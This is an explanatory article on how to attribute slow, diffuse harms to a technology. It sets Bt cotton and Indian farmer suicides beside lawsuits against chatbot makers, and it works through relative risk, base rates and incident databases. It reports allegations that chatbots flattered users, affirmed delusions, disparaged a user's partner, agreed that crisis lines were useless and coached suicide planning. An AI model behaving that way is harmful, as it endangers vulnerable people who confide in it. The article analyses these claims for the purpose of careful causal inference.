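# Did a widely used AI system cause a slow, widespread harm? Attribution under disputed evidence, with the case of Bt cotton

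## What it means to say that a technology caused a widespread harm

Attribution is the judgement that a particular technology caused some or all of an observed harm. Investigating an air crash or a factory explosion may be slow, but the harm to be explained is clear because it happened in one place on one day. A diffuse harm is spread over many people, usually builds slowly and has several causes, so it can't be seen in any single event. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in whole populations, have dealt with such harms since at least the 1950s, when they were trying to work out how much lung cancer smoking caused. Most of the concepts for thinking about diffuse harm come from them, though the same problem arises with crops and software.

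Bt cotton is cotton with added genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which make the plant produce a toxin that kills bollworms, a major cotton pest. It went on official sale in India in 2002 and about ten years later covered more than 90% of the country's cotton land, according to the statistician Ian Plewis (2014) in *GM Cotton and Suicide Rates for Indian Farmers*. Critics blamed it for suicides among farmers. They argued that the seed was expensive and had to be bought again every year, that the crop was prone to fail, and that mounting debts drove some farmers to take their own lives. In 2008 the then Prince Charles spoke of suicides "stemming in part from the failure of many GM crop varieties". That same year, Gruère, Mehta-Bhatt and Sengupta (2008) of the International Food Policy Research Institute concluded in *Bt Cotton and farmer suicides in India* that the seed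 was "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for the suicides and that many other factors had probably mattered more. The campaigner Vandana Shiva accused them of covering up the risks in *Toxic Genes and Toxic Papers*.

Chatbots are the newer case. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Florida had already sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege, among many other things, that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. Private plaintiffs, including bereaved families, have also sued, and by December one San Francisco judge had 33 of these cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In response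 to the states, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### Five questions that public argument runs together

People who argue about either case tend to slide between these:

1. Did the harm become more common?
2. Did the technology raise it across the population?
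3. Did the technology cause this particular case?
4. Which feature or version was responsible?
5. What is the net effect, benefits included?

Whether a harm increased and whether a technology contributed to it are separate questions. Farmer suicides could rise because crop prices fell, even if Bt cotton seed had no effect. They could also hold steady if expensive seed pushed them up while a debt-relief scheme pushed them down, so a flat national trend would not rule out an effect of the seed. The answer can also depend on the scale of the analysis. Gruère and Sengupta (2011), in *Bt Cotton and Farmer Suicides in India*, found no "resurgence" of farmer suicides in the available data, but allowed that in specific districts and years Bt cotton may have contributed indirectly to debts that led to suicides.

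The 2008 finding that Bt cotton was "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for farmer suicides means that some farmers who never planted it died by suicide, and that the great majority of those who planted it did not. This rules out the claim that the seed alone explains the deaths. But smoking causes lung cancer, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. The same description fits anything that slightly raises a low risk, as the cause of a diffuse harm does. The finding therefore leaves open whether the seed raised the suicide rate by some smaller amount.

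Whether a technology harmed a particular person is a separate question from whether it raised the rate of harm in a population. A chatbot might lead to the death of one teenager who would otherwise have lived, without measurably changing any national figure. Good data might also show a raised rate without identifying anyone the technology harmed, and we could then give only a probability that it caused any particular case.

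The states' lawsuits show how easily people can confuse these questions. As Bernard and Hendrix read the complaints, the primary charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A court could uphold that charge based on particular failures and internal warnings, without proof that suicide or psychosis became more common in Arizona. Newspaper readers may well still take such a verdict as an answer to the population question.

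"The technology" can refer to more than one thing. Indian farmers were planting more than 800 varieties of Bt cotton by the time Plewis wrote, so a crop failure might reflect the added gene, the variety that carried it, the price of the seed, or a poor match between plant and place. Gruère and colleagues attributed the failures they found mainly to the context in which farmers planted the seed. ChatGPT has also changed quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide and found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. If that is right, a study that pools users of both models averages over two rather different exposures, and a finding about 2024 may not hold for 2026. "The technology" can also mean particular features, as in the San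 Francisco cases, where the families argue that OpenAI's design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and amount to product defects.

Benefits come last and are often left out. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a paper on how to interpret counts of AI failures, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) say that a full analysis must subtract whatever harm the technology prevents by displacing other causes of harm. A chatbot that mishandles some conversations with suicidal people may steer others to a crisis line. Plewis points out that if Bt cotton seed raised a farmer's profit, it should have eased his debts, and one would then expect fewer suicides rather than more. One therefore has to find out whether the crop was profitable before one can tell whether it increased or reduced suicides.

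### Comparing with what would have happened

All of these questions except whether the harm became more common depend on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people without the technology. For a cotton farmer who bought Bt seed in 2005, it is the debt he would have carried that year with ordinary seed. Nobody can observe that, so investigators use other people, or the same people at another time, as a comparison. The argument is then nearly always about whether the comparison is good enough.

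*Exposure* is contact with the technology that could produce the harm. Researchers may measure it in people, conversations, fields or jobs, and the choice of unit matters. If they count users, a pupil who asks for help with one essay counts the same as a man who confides in a chatbot every night for months, though few people would expect the two to run the same risk.

The *base rate* is how often the harm occurs in a comparable population without the technology. If 10 in every 100,000 non-users develop an illness each year, about 10 in every 100,000 similar users will develop it too, even if the technology is harmless. OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2025. It estimated that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It added that such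 distress exists in every human society, so a large user base is bound to include some people who experience it. At the roughly 850 million weekly users that Mengesha and colleagues give for December 2025, 0.15% would be nearly 1.3 million people. This number alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused their distress. It would need to be compared with the share of similar non-users who were in the same state in the same week, and that figure is missing.

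Turning a count of harms into a rate also requires a *denominator*, the number of people or uses at risk. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations where the user was seeking support. The total rose from about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to a third. The failure rates, and the totals calculated from them, are probably too high, because the rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately hard conversations, and OpenAI warns that errors on those tests do not represent ordinary traffic. On these estimates, chatbots did more harm overall but became safer per conversation, which the totals alone would not show.

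Comparisons between users and non-users go wrong in a few well-known ways. A *confounder* is a factor that affects both who is exposed and who is harmed, and so can mimic or hide an effect. Losing a job, for example, may give someone more time to spend with a chatbot and may also make them depressed. *Selection* occurs when people who adopt a technology already differ from those who do not. In Plewis's cotton example, more productive farmers choose Bt seed, so their fields would out-yield their neighbours' even if the new gene had no effect. In *reverse causation*, the harm or its early signs lead people to the technology, as when someone who already has suicidal thoughts opens a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning.

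These errors can bias results in either direction. Reverse causation makes chatbots look worse than they are. Selection of the kind Plewis describes would make Bt cotton look better than it is, and if prosperous farmers are also at lower risk of suicide, it could conceal a real harm. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, notes that most investigators outside randomised studies still write "association" rather than "effect" even after adjusting for every known confounder, because an unknown one may remain.

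### How much of the harm is due to the exposure

Suppose someone has found a fair comparison. The usual summary is the *relative risk*, RR:

RR = rate of harm among the exposed ÷ rate among comparable unexposed people

If 11 in every 100,000 users suffer the harm each year, against 10 in every 100,000 comparable non-users, then RR = 1.1. Of the 11 cases among the users, 10 would have happened anyway and one is extra. The *attributable fraction* is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, and among exposed people it is

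(RR − 1) / RR

which here is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

To get the share of *all* cases, among users and non-users together, one also needs p, the share of the population with the exposure. The general definition, as *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives it, is the actual rate in the population minus the rate that would hold if nobody had the exposure, divided by the actual rate. Call the unexposed rate r. A fraction p of people have the rate r × RR and the rest have the rate r, so the population as a whole has the rate r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Subtract r, divide, and r cancels:

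population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The epidemiologist M. L. Levin introduced this measure in a 1953 paper on lung cancer. It works for any exposure and any outcome. *Diabetes and tuberculosis*, for instance, uses it to estimate the share of tuberculosis that would disappear without diabetes.

If 30% of people use a technology that raises the risk of some harm by a tenth (p = 0.3 and RR = 1.1), the formula gives 0.03/1.03, or about 2.9% of all cases. In an imaginary country with 50,000 cases a year, that is about 1,460 people. If they had all been harmed in one afternoon, there would be a public inquiry. But if the technology took five years to spread, the annual count would rise from 48,540 to 50,000 by only about 0.6% a year. Chance alone moves a count of this size by about 0.4% from year to year, so a careful statistician might just detect the trend if nothing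 else were changing. But other things are always changing, and a recession, an ageing population or a change in how officials record the cause of death can easily move the count by several per cent in either direction.

A different kind of harm can produce a similar total. Compare a technology that only 1% of people use but that triples their risk:

| | Wide use, weak effect | Narrow use, strong effect |
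|---|---|---|
| Share of people exposed (p) | 30% | 1% |
| Relative risk (RR) | 1.1 | 3 |
| Cases among exposed people, out of 50,000 in all | 16,020 | 1,470 |
| Extra cases due to the exposure | 1,460 | 980 |
| Attributable fraction among the exposed | 9% | 67% |
| Population attributable fraction | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Neither case would stand out in the national figures. In the narrow case, two out of three harmed users would not have been harmed without the technology, and a doctor who saw a few of them might well notice. In the wide case, only one in eleven would have avoided harm without it.

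Both formulas depend on an accurate RR, and an RR of 1.1 is fragile. A modest confounder can produce one when the technology caused no extra cases, or hide a real one. Levin's formula can also mislead when there is confounding, and *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) examines how large that error is and how to correct it. *Public Health Impact of Extremely Low-Frequency Electromagnetic Fields* uses an alternative formula for power lines and childhood leukaemia. It multiplies the exposed share of the *cases* by (RR − 1)/RR, and it is valid with an RR adjusted for confounders. (In the table's first column, 32% of cases are among exposed people, and 32% of 9% is again 2.9%.) However, this formula requires knowing how many of the people harmed had used the technology, and the official Indian suicide figures that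 Plewis worked with give state, occupation and sex but not the seed used.

Even a perfectly accurate RR reflects only the *excess*, the number of cases beyond those that would have occurred without the technology. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* distinguishes this from the number of cases in which the exposure played a causal part, which can be larger and which no study can estimate directly. If a chatbot pushed 1,000 people into a crisis and kept 1,000 others out of one, the excess would be zero and the RR would be 1, even though the chatbot had harmed 1,000 people. The excess also leaves out people who would have come to the same harm later in the study anyway but whom the technology harmed sooner.

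Attributable fractions for different causes also do not have to add up to 100%. Several causes can contribute to one case, so some epidemiologists accept totals above 100%. This matters in the cotton dispute because the critics say the seed contributed to suicides through debt. A death that happened this way would be attributable to both the debt and the seed, so evidence that debt lay behind most suicides would not by itself be evidence against the seed being a cause.

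### Why the methods of accident investigation fall short

An air-crash investigator starts from one crash and works backwards through the flight recorder, the maintenance logs and the wreckage. This works very well, and Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic monitoring of incidents with making aviation, nuclear power and health care safer. But the investigator's method depends on the base rate of crashes being close to zero for sound aircraft in ordinary weather. Because it is, once investigators find a cracked part that could have brought the plane down, nobody seriously asks whether the plane would have crashed that morning anyway.

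When the harm is suicide or depression, the first question is whether it would have happened without the technology, and the records of the case seldom settle that. An investigator with complete files on all 16,020 harmed users in the table might still be unable to tell which of them, about 1,460, were harmed by the technology, because the others used the same product and had the same kinds of trouble. Closer reading of the files would not solve this. The investigator also needs information about unharmed users and non-users, who have no files, because the evidence for the effect is the difference between the rates of harm among users and non-users.

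Chatbot transcripts are something like a plane's flight recorder. A transcript can show that a system gave a dreadful answer to a desperate person, which is strong evidence about a particular feature or version and what its maker should fix. But it can't show what the person would have done with a better answer or without a chatbot. The transcripts that reach a court also come from people who suffered harm, since people whom a chatbot talked out of harming themselves have no reason to sue.

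Collecting more incidents has related problems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report the harm, how widely the technology is used, and how often each use causes harm. Databases that draw on news stories also over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. They conclude that some harms, including self-harm involving chatbots, are too diffuse, private or personal for anyone to report, and they recommend using surveys and company data to study them.

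Plewis described a study that might have established cause for Bt cotton, but nobody carried it out. It would have been very large, covering all the cotton-growing states and following individual farmers from before they decided whether to adopt the seed until well afterwards. Such a study has to start early, because once the seed is planted on nine-tenths of the cotton land, few farmers remain unexposed, and those few are unlikely to be typical. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. Their estimate adds up the users of different products, so it must count some people twice.

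## Individual cases: deaths, news stories and lawsuits

When a technology spreads as fast as Bt cotton or ChatGPT did, the first evidence of harm is usually an individual case. A family finds a long chatbot conversation on a dead son's phone, or a reporter visits a cotton farmer's widow. Such cases can appear years before any study compares users with non-users.

A well-documented case can establish a lot. Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in 2025 at 24, and her mother sued OpenAI the following June. According to the complaint, as reported in The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), Alice began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computer problems and a year later was asking it about her suicidal thoughts. At first it told her to contact a crisis line. Her mother alleges that after OpenAI made ChatGPT's answers sound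 more human, it began to act like a friend, criticised Alice's partner, and agreed with her when she said that crisis lines were no help.

If the chat logs confirm this account, they establish what the system said and in what order events happened, and they may link the change in its answers to a particular update. They would also show that a chatbot can undermine its own earlier advice to seek help, which is one possible mechanism of harm. But they don't show how many other users got such answers, or what would have happened without them.

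The choice of excerpts also matters, because a few dreadful messages could come from a conversation that was otherwise full of referrals to help or from one that was equally bad throughout. The parents of a teenager named Raine are suing OpenAI over his death. According to The Decoder, OpenAI complained that they had quoted only selected chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

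Occasionally a single case also comes close to showing whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital with paranoia and then began to hallucinate. He had bromide poisoning, because he had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide poisoning was common a century ago but is now so rare that he was unlikely to have it by coincidence, so his doctors could identify what had made him ill without a control group. ChatGPT's part is less certain, because they never saw his conversation. The same reasoning doesn't apply to suicide, which is much more common and has many causes.

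If a person's delusions fade when he stops using a chatbot and return when he starts again, that is fairly good evidence that the chatbot contributed. Doctors use the same test on suspected side effects of drugs, but it can't be used when the person has died. People who stop using a chatbot have also often just started treatment or begun sleeping properly, which could also explain why their delusions faded.

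### What the newspapers reported

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed press accounts of people who came to psychiatric harm after using a chatbot. The search took the first 100 Google News results for each query and produced 214 articles, of which 71 described a specific case and met the other criteria. These 71 articles, published in English or French between September 2025 and January 2026, covered 36 cases. Two coders recorded what the articles contained but did not check them against medical or court records, because the aim was to study the reporting, not verify the events.

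The review's percentages are shares of articles. According to its abstract, 35 of 61 "cases" were suicide deaths, but the review has only 36 cases. The 61 are articles with complete coding, and a death that ten newspapers covered can count ten times. The finding that 40 of the 61 articles describe a fatal outcome therefore measures newspaper coverage, and can't be used to calculate the share of cases or users with a fatal outcome.

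Newspapers also prefer some cases to others. Among articles about cases with a known outcome, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. A 14-year-old's death is national news, but newspapers don't report on a 14-year-old who becomes withdrawn and miserable over a winter, so these figures don't show that chatbots are more lethal for children.

Most of the evidence in the articles came from one side. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of the 61 coded articles, relatives' testimony in 8, legal complaints in 7, and police or medical documents in only one. Five articles stated outright that a chatbot had caused the harm. Two of these relied on relatives, one on chat logs, and two on other or unspecified evidence. More than half of the 71 articles did not make clear whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four raised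 any alternative explanation.

Hudon nevertheless finds "a credible risk that merits attention" because the stories consistently describe users who confided in a chatbot for months and spiralled into crisis as it agreed with them. This consistency suggests a mechanism to look for, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the articles are not independent of one another or of the lawsuits. Of the 45 articles coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawyer picks clients whose stories fit a legal theory, a reporter takes a narrative and transcripts from the complaint, and the resulting article may bring the lawyer another client with a similar experience. Treating press reports and lawsuits as separate bodies of evidence therefore largely counts the same people twice, and adding incident databases, which draw mostly on news, can count them a third time.

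### The lawsuits and what courts have decided

The plaintiffs' lawyers set out their causal claim against OpenAI in a memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which brought 12 of the suits together. They claim that ChatGPT makes some users dependent on it and crowds out the people around them because it remembers intimate details, imitates human warmth, flatters its users, prompts them to keep talking and is available at any hour. They claim that it then affirms the dependent user's despairing or delusional thoughts and fails to recognise a crisis.

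That chain can be tested one link at a time. For instance, a company's records could show whether the memory feature lengthened conversations and whether longer conversations led to worse answers. The last link, from a bad answer to a death, is much harder to test.

The same conversations with a chatbot might be a cause of one death and not of another. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had conversations with ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Daily Journal (2026), a state lawsuit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal lawsuit is about whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case for the state case, because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything.

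One of the newer suits tries to address the counterfactual by ruling out other causes. Mathias Habib was 15 when he died by suicide, after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), he had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, it removes some obvious alternatives and strengthens the case. But police usually look for signs of a crime or an evident reason, and a teenager can hide a great deal from his parents and the police. Some people with no known mental illness also died by suicide before chatbots existed.

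Google faces similar claims over its Gemini chatbot. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges that two months of conversations with Gemini drew his son into an imagined war and then to suicide. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. A North Carolina couple have also sued Google over Gemini on school laptops. They say it led their healthy 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

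In a filing in the Raine case, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI blamed the harm, in whole or in part, on the teenager's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also said it would have to disclose "difficult facts" about his mental health. In the Carrier case, OpenAI said the version of ChatGPT that Alice used is no longer available.

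Only some of these replies concern causation. The misuse argument is mainly about who is responsible, and a product can contribute to a death even if its user broke the rules. Withdrawing a version is relevant to the risk for current ChatGPT users, but doesn't settle what the old version did. Google's point about crisis lines shows that a safeguard worked at least part of the time, though other messages in the same conversation could still have done harm. The facts about Raine's mental health do bear on causation, because they support the claim that he might well have died without ChatGPT. Evaluating that claim would require the death rate among teenagers in a similar state.

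By late 2026, no court had decided in any of these cases whether a chatbot caused a death. The case that got furthest concerned Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish what had happened to Setzer.

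The parties then agreed to settle in January 2026, and the judge dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several other suits at about the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones to avoid costs, publicity or the risk of a large verdict, so the settlements are poor evidence either way.

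The cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. A legal survey on Mondaq from January 2026 noted that the Raine court had not resolved duty, defect or causation. The February order then halted further challenges to the complaints until a judge could take charge of all the cases together. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that in July the judge was still planning how to proceed and that the litigation could last for years. The plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect at least 50 suits.

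The February order covered 12 suits, and by late July OpenAI faced about two dozen, by Swift's count. This increase does not show that harm rose, because families often find lawyers long after the event, and publicity about the first suits leads other families to search a relative's phone. When a court does rule on causation, it will apply a legal standard of proof to one person's history, which will not settle whether the system caused harm across the population.

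### How many deaths coincidence would produce

For suicide, public figures give a rough base rate. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025. If they died at the world's average rate, the expected number of deaths would be

850,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 76,500 a year

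or about 210 a day. All of these people would have used ChatGPT in a typical week, so most would have used it within days of their death. In 20 of the articles that Hudon reviewed, the harm came within 48 hours of using a chatbot. That sounds damning, but even if every weekly user opened ChatGPT on only one day in seven, about two-sevenths of the 76,500, or nearly 22,000 people a year, would have used it in their last 48 hours by chance.

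Coincidences also increase as the number of users grows. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, which gives 63,000 expected deaths a year. Four months later the expected yearly number was 13,500 higher, only because more people were using ChatGPT.

Suppose using ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide by 5%. That adds about 3,800 deaths a year, more than a hundred times the number of cases in Hudon's review. If it instead lowers the risk by 5%, because it steers people to help or keeps them company, it prevents about 3,800 deaths a year.

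| Effect on users' risk | Expected deaths among users in a year | 36 cases as a share of those deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 72,700 | 0.050% |
| None | 76,500 | 0.047% |
| 5% higher | 80,300 | 0.045% |

The last column generously assumes that all 36 cases were deaths within a single year. To use press reports to tell which row is right, one would have to know what fraction of such deaths newspapers report. The estimate would have to be within a few per cent of the true value, and nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. The 36 cases are therefore consistent with a chatbot that kills thousands of people a year and with one that saves thousands. They don't prove an epidemic, nor do they show that the harm is negligible among 850 million users, because 36 counts only the cases that reporters found and wrote about, and the true number could be far larger.

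The figure of 76,500 is only a first approximation, because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. The proper method is to group users by country, age and sex, multiply the number in each group by that group's suicide rate, and add the results. Country alone makes a large difference. The plaintiffs' memorandum gives 67.7 million weekly users in the United States, where the suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000. At that rate, about 9,500 American users would be expected to die by suicide each year, compared with 6,100 at the world's rate.

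Age and sex also affect the total. Suicide is very rare among children, and the worldwide rate for men is more than twice the rate for women, so having many teenage users would lower the total and having many male users would raise it. If all the adjustments together brought the average rate to 7 per 100,000, the total would be 59,500, and at 12 per 100,000 it would be 102,000. Either way, tens of thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if the system caused none of the deaths. The adjustments matter much more for detecting a 5% effect, because an error of one death per 100,000 in the assumed rate changes the total by 8,500, more than twice the size of that effect.

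In most of the publicised cases, the person had talked to ChatGPT about suicide or despair, often for months. There must be fewer coincidental suicides among such users than among all users, so a closer comparison is with the roughly 1.3 million people who, on OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Nobody has published their suicide rate. If it were 20 times the world average, or 180 per 100,000 a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, about 2,300 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT's answers made no difference.

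This narrower calculation is much less certain than the first, since the multiplier is a guess and OpenAI detects such conversations imperfectly. But 2,300 is still far more than 36. Some conversations will therefore look terrible in hindsight whether or not the chatbot does harm, because people in despair now confide in chatbots and some of them die. Comparing the death rates of people who got bad answers and similar people who got good ones could separate harm from coincidence.

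### Farmers who died and farmers who lived

Indian newspapers in the 2000s ran similar stories, in which a cotton crop failed, a moneylender pressed for payment and a farmer took his life. Some researchers went further and used psychological autopsy, a method in which an interviewer asks relatives and others about a dead person's debts, health, drinking, moods and quarrels. In the better studies, researchers also interviewed similar people who were still alive, or their families, which turned a collection of cases into a case-control study.

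Comparison with living farmers is essential because they may have the same troubles as those who died. The economist Srijit Mishra studied 111 farmer suicides in three cotton districts for the government of Maharashtra, in *Suicide of Farmers in Maharashtra* (2006). Nearly nine in ten of the dead were in debt, but a national survey in 2003 had found almost half of all Indian farm households in debt. Mishra therefore compared the families of the dead with those of living farmers and found that the families of the dead owed more. He also found addiction in more than a quarter of the cases and poor health in about a fifth, and many of the men had several problems at once.

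*Risk Factors for Farmers' Suicides in Central Rural India* (Bhise and Behere, 2016) compared 98 farmers who had died by suicide with 98 matched living farmers in Vidarbha, the cotton region of eastern Maharashtra. Those who had died were more likely to have had debts, especially to several lenders or for purposes other than farming, and to have leased out their land. They were also more likely to have had a psychiatric or physical illness, a failed crop, conflicts with other people, or a female relative's marriage to pay for.

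Further south, *Risk factors for suicide in rural south India* (Manoranjitham and colleagues, 2010) compared 100 people who had died by suicide with 100 living neighbours of the same age and sex. The sample included villagers in general, not only farmers. Continuing stress, chronic pain, living alone and the recent end of a relationship were all associated with a higher risk. Only 37 of the 100 dead had a psychiatric diagnosis, most often alcohol dependence or a severe reaction to stress. This is relevant to the Habib case because it suggests that the absence of a diagnosed illness is weak evidence that something unusual, such as a chatbot, was responsible.

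Together, these studies make it unlikely that any single factor, such as seed, debt or drink, accounts for most of the deaths. They provide much less evidence on whether Bt cotton was one of several causes, because of how matched pairs are analysed. Suppose that in 30 pairs only the dead farmer had debts, and in 10 pairs only his living match did. The odds ratio is then 30/10, or 3, which is close to the relative risk because suicide is rare. Pairs in which both men had debts, or neither did, don't affect this ratio.

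If nine farmers in ten plant Bt cotton, a study of 98 pairs would be expected to include only about 18 in which one man planted it and the other didn't. For a conventional statistical test to rule out chance, the dead man would have to be the Bt planter in at least 14 of those 18, an odds ratio of 3.5. A study of this size would almost certainly miss a 10% increase in risk, or even a doubling.

Even with a bigger sample, investigators would have to decide whether to adjust for debt. They normally do, since it is a strong risk factor for suicide. But the critics claim that the seed led to suicide *through* debt, so comparing only farmers with equal debts would remove the effect they allege. Leaving debt out would bias the comparison if farmers who were already in debt chose their seed differently from the others. To separate earlier debt from debt the seed may have caused, investigators need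 to know what each farmer owed before he first bought Bt seed, and an interview with his widow years later may not establish that.

Relatives' memories can also bias the comparison. A bereaved family has gone over the last months many times in search of a reason, while a living farmer's family has had no cause to. Suppose that 60% of the men in each group had serious debts, and that the bereaved relatives reported every case but the living men's relatives remembered or mentioned only three-quarters. The recorded rates would be 60% and 45%, giving an odds ratio of about 1.8 when the true value is 1.

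Families also have reasons to favour some explanations. Maharashtra compensates families for a farmer's suicide only if officials accept that farming debts lay behind it, so relatives have a motive to stress debt and say little about alcohol. Drinking and mental illness carry stigma, and a relative who had quarrelled with the dead man may prefer not to mention it. Interviewers know which families are bereaved and may question them more closely. These studies probably overstate debt and understate drinking and family conflict, but no one knows by how much. Loan records from before the death would be a partial check, but much of the borrowing is from private moneylenders and leaves few records.

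A case-control study of chatbots could avoid much of this problem because the conversations are recorded and dated. With consent from users and families, and access to the companies' logs, investigators could compare the conversations of people who died with those of living users of the same age and country who had disclosed similar distress. They would not have to ask a grieving parent to remember what the chatbot said, and reviewers could grade its answers without knowing which users had died.

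## Counts of incidents and reports from users

An incident database gathers individual cases so that people can look for patterns across them. The two best-known AI incident databases both rely mainly on news stories but collect them in different ways.

People compile the AI Incident Database by hand. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly from 123 named contributors, and held 1,460 incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors come across an article while reading the news and send it in. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58 in early 2025.

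*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a source to describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and a harm or near miss. The AI must also pass a "but-for" test, in which the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The AI need not be the only or main cause.

This but-for test keeps out stories that merely mention AI, such as a conventional security lapse that exposes staff data from a company's AI programme. But applying it requires knowing what would have happened without the AI, and an editor with three news articles about a suicide can't know that. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) says that the answer may be unattainable. Atherton and McGregor accept that the database records public allegations without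 establishing whether they are true. An entry therefore means that someone has publicly and plausibly alleged that the incident would not have happened without AI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. A commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Another model writes the title and summary and records details such as the type of harm. The OECD does not verify the stories. By mid-2026 its monitor held 9,218 incidents, about six times as many as the AI Incident Database.

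### Why slow harms rarely get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm's route into a database as a series of filters. Someone must notice the harm, connect it to AI and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions.

The losses at these six filters compound. If, for illustration, a sudden harm had a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow one had a 30% chance, 53% of sudden harms would enter the database but only 0.07% of slow ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would hold more than 700 sudden harms for every slow one.

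A fatal crash involving a driverless car passes the filters easily, because police attend, regulators investigate and nobody doubts that the car was driving itself. The case of a teenager who sleeps badly and sees less of his friends after a year of late-night conversations with a chatbot would probably fail the first or second filter. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, concludes that databases probably undercount harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because these harms rarely produce an event to report.

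Counts of harm to workers have the same problem. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both databases in August 2024. Only 57 of the 721 incidents then in the AI Incident Database clearly concerned AI's effects on workers. The OECD monitor listed workers as affected in 600 American incidents since January 2023, but these were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where performers and writers were publicly fighting the use of their work and likenesses. A graduate who isn't hired because AI has reduced a firm's need for junior staff may never learn the reason, and reporters can't cover it if nobody notices.

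The editors' rules also exclude some of the best evidence of diffuse harm. If a study reports a pattern but doesn't identify particular events, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file it as an "issue", a separate category from incidents. A large, careful study that found chatbots raised the rate of depression among their users by 5% would not add to the database's count of incidents. Practice seems to have been looser in 2024, when Paeth and colleagues wrote that they indexed some society-wide harms as incidents, such as YouTube reportedly recommending election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result.

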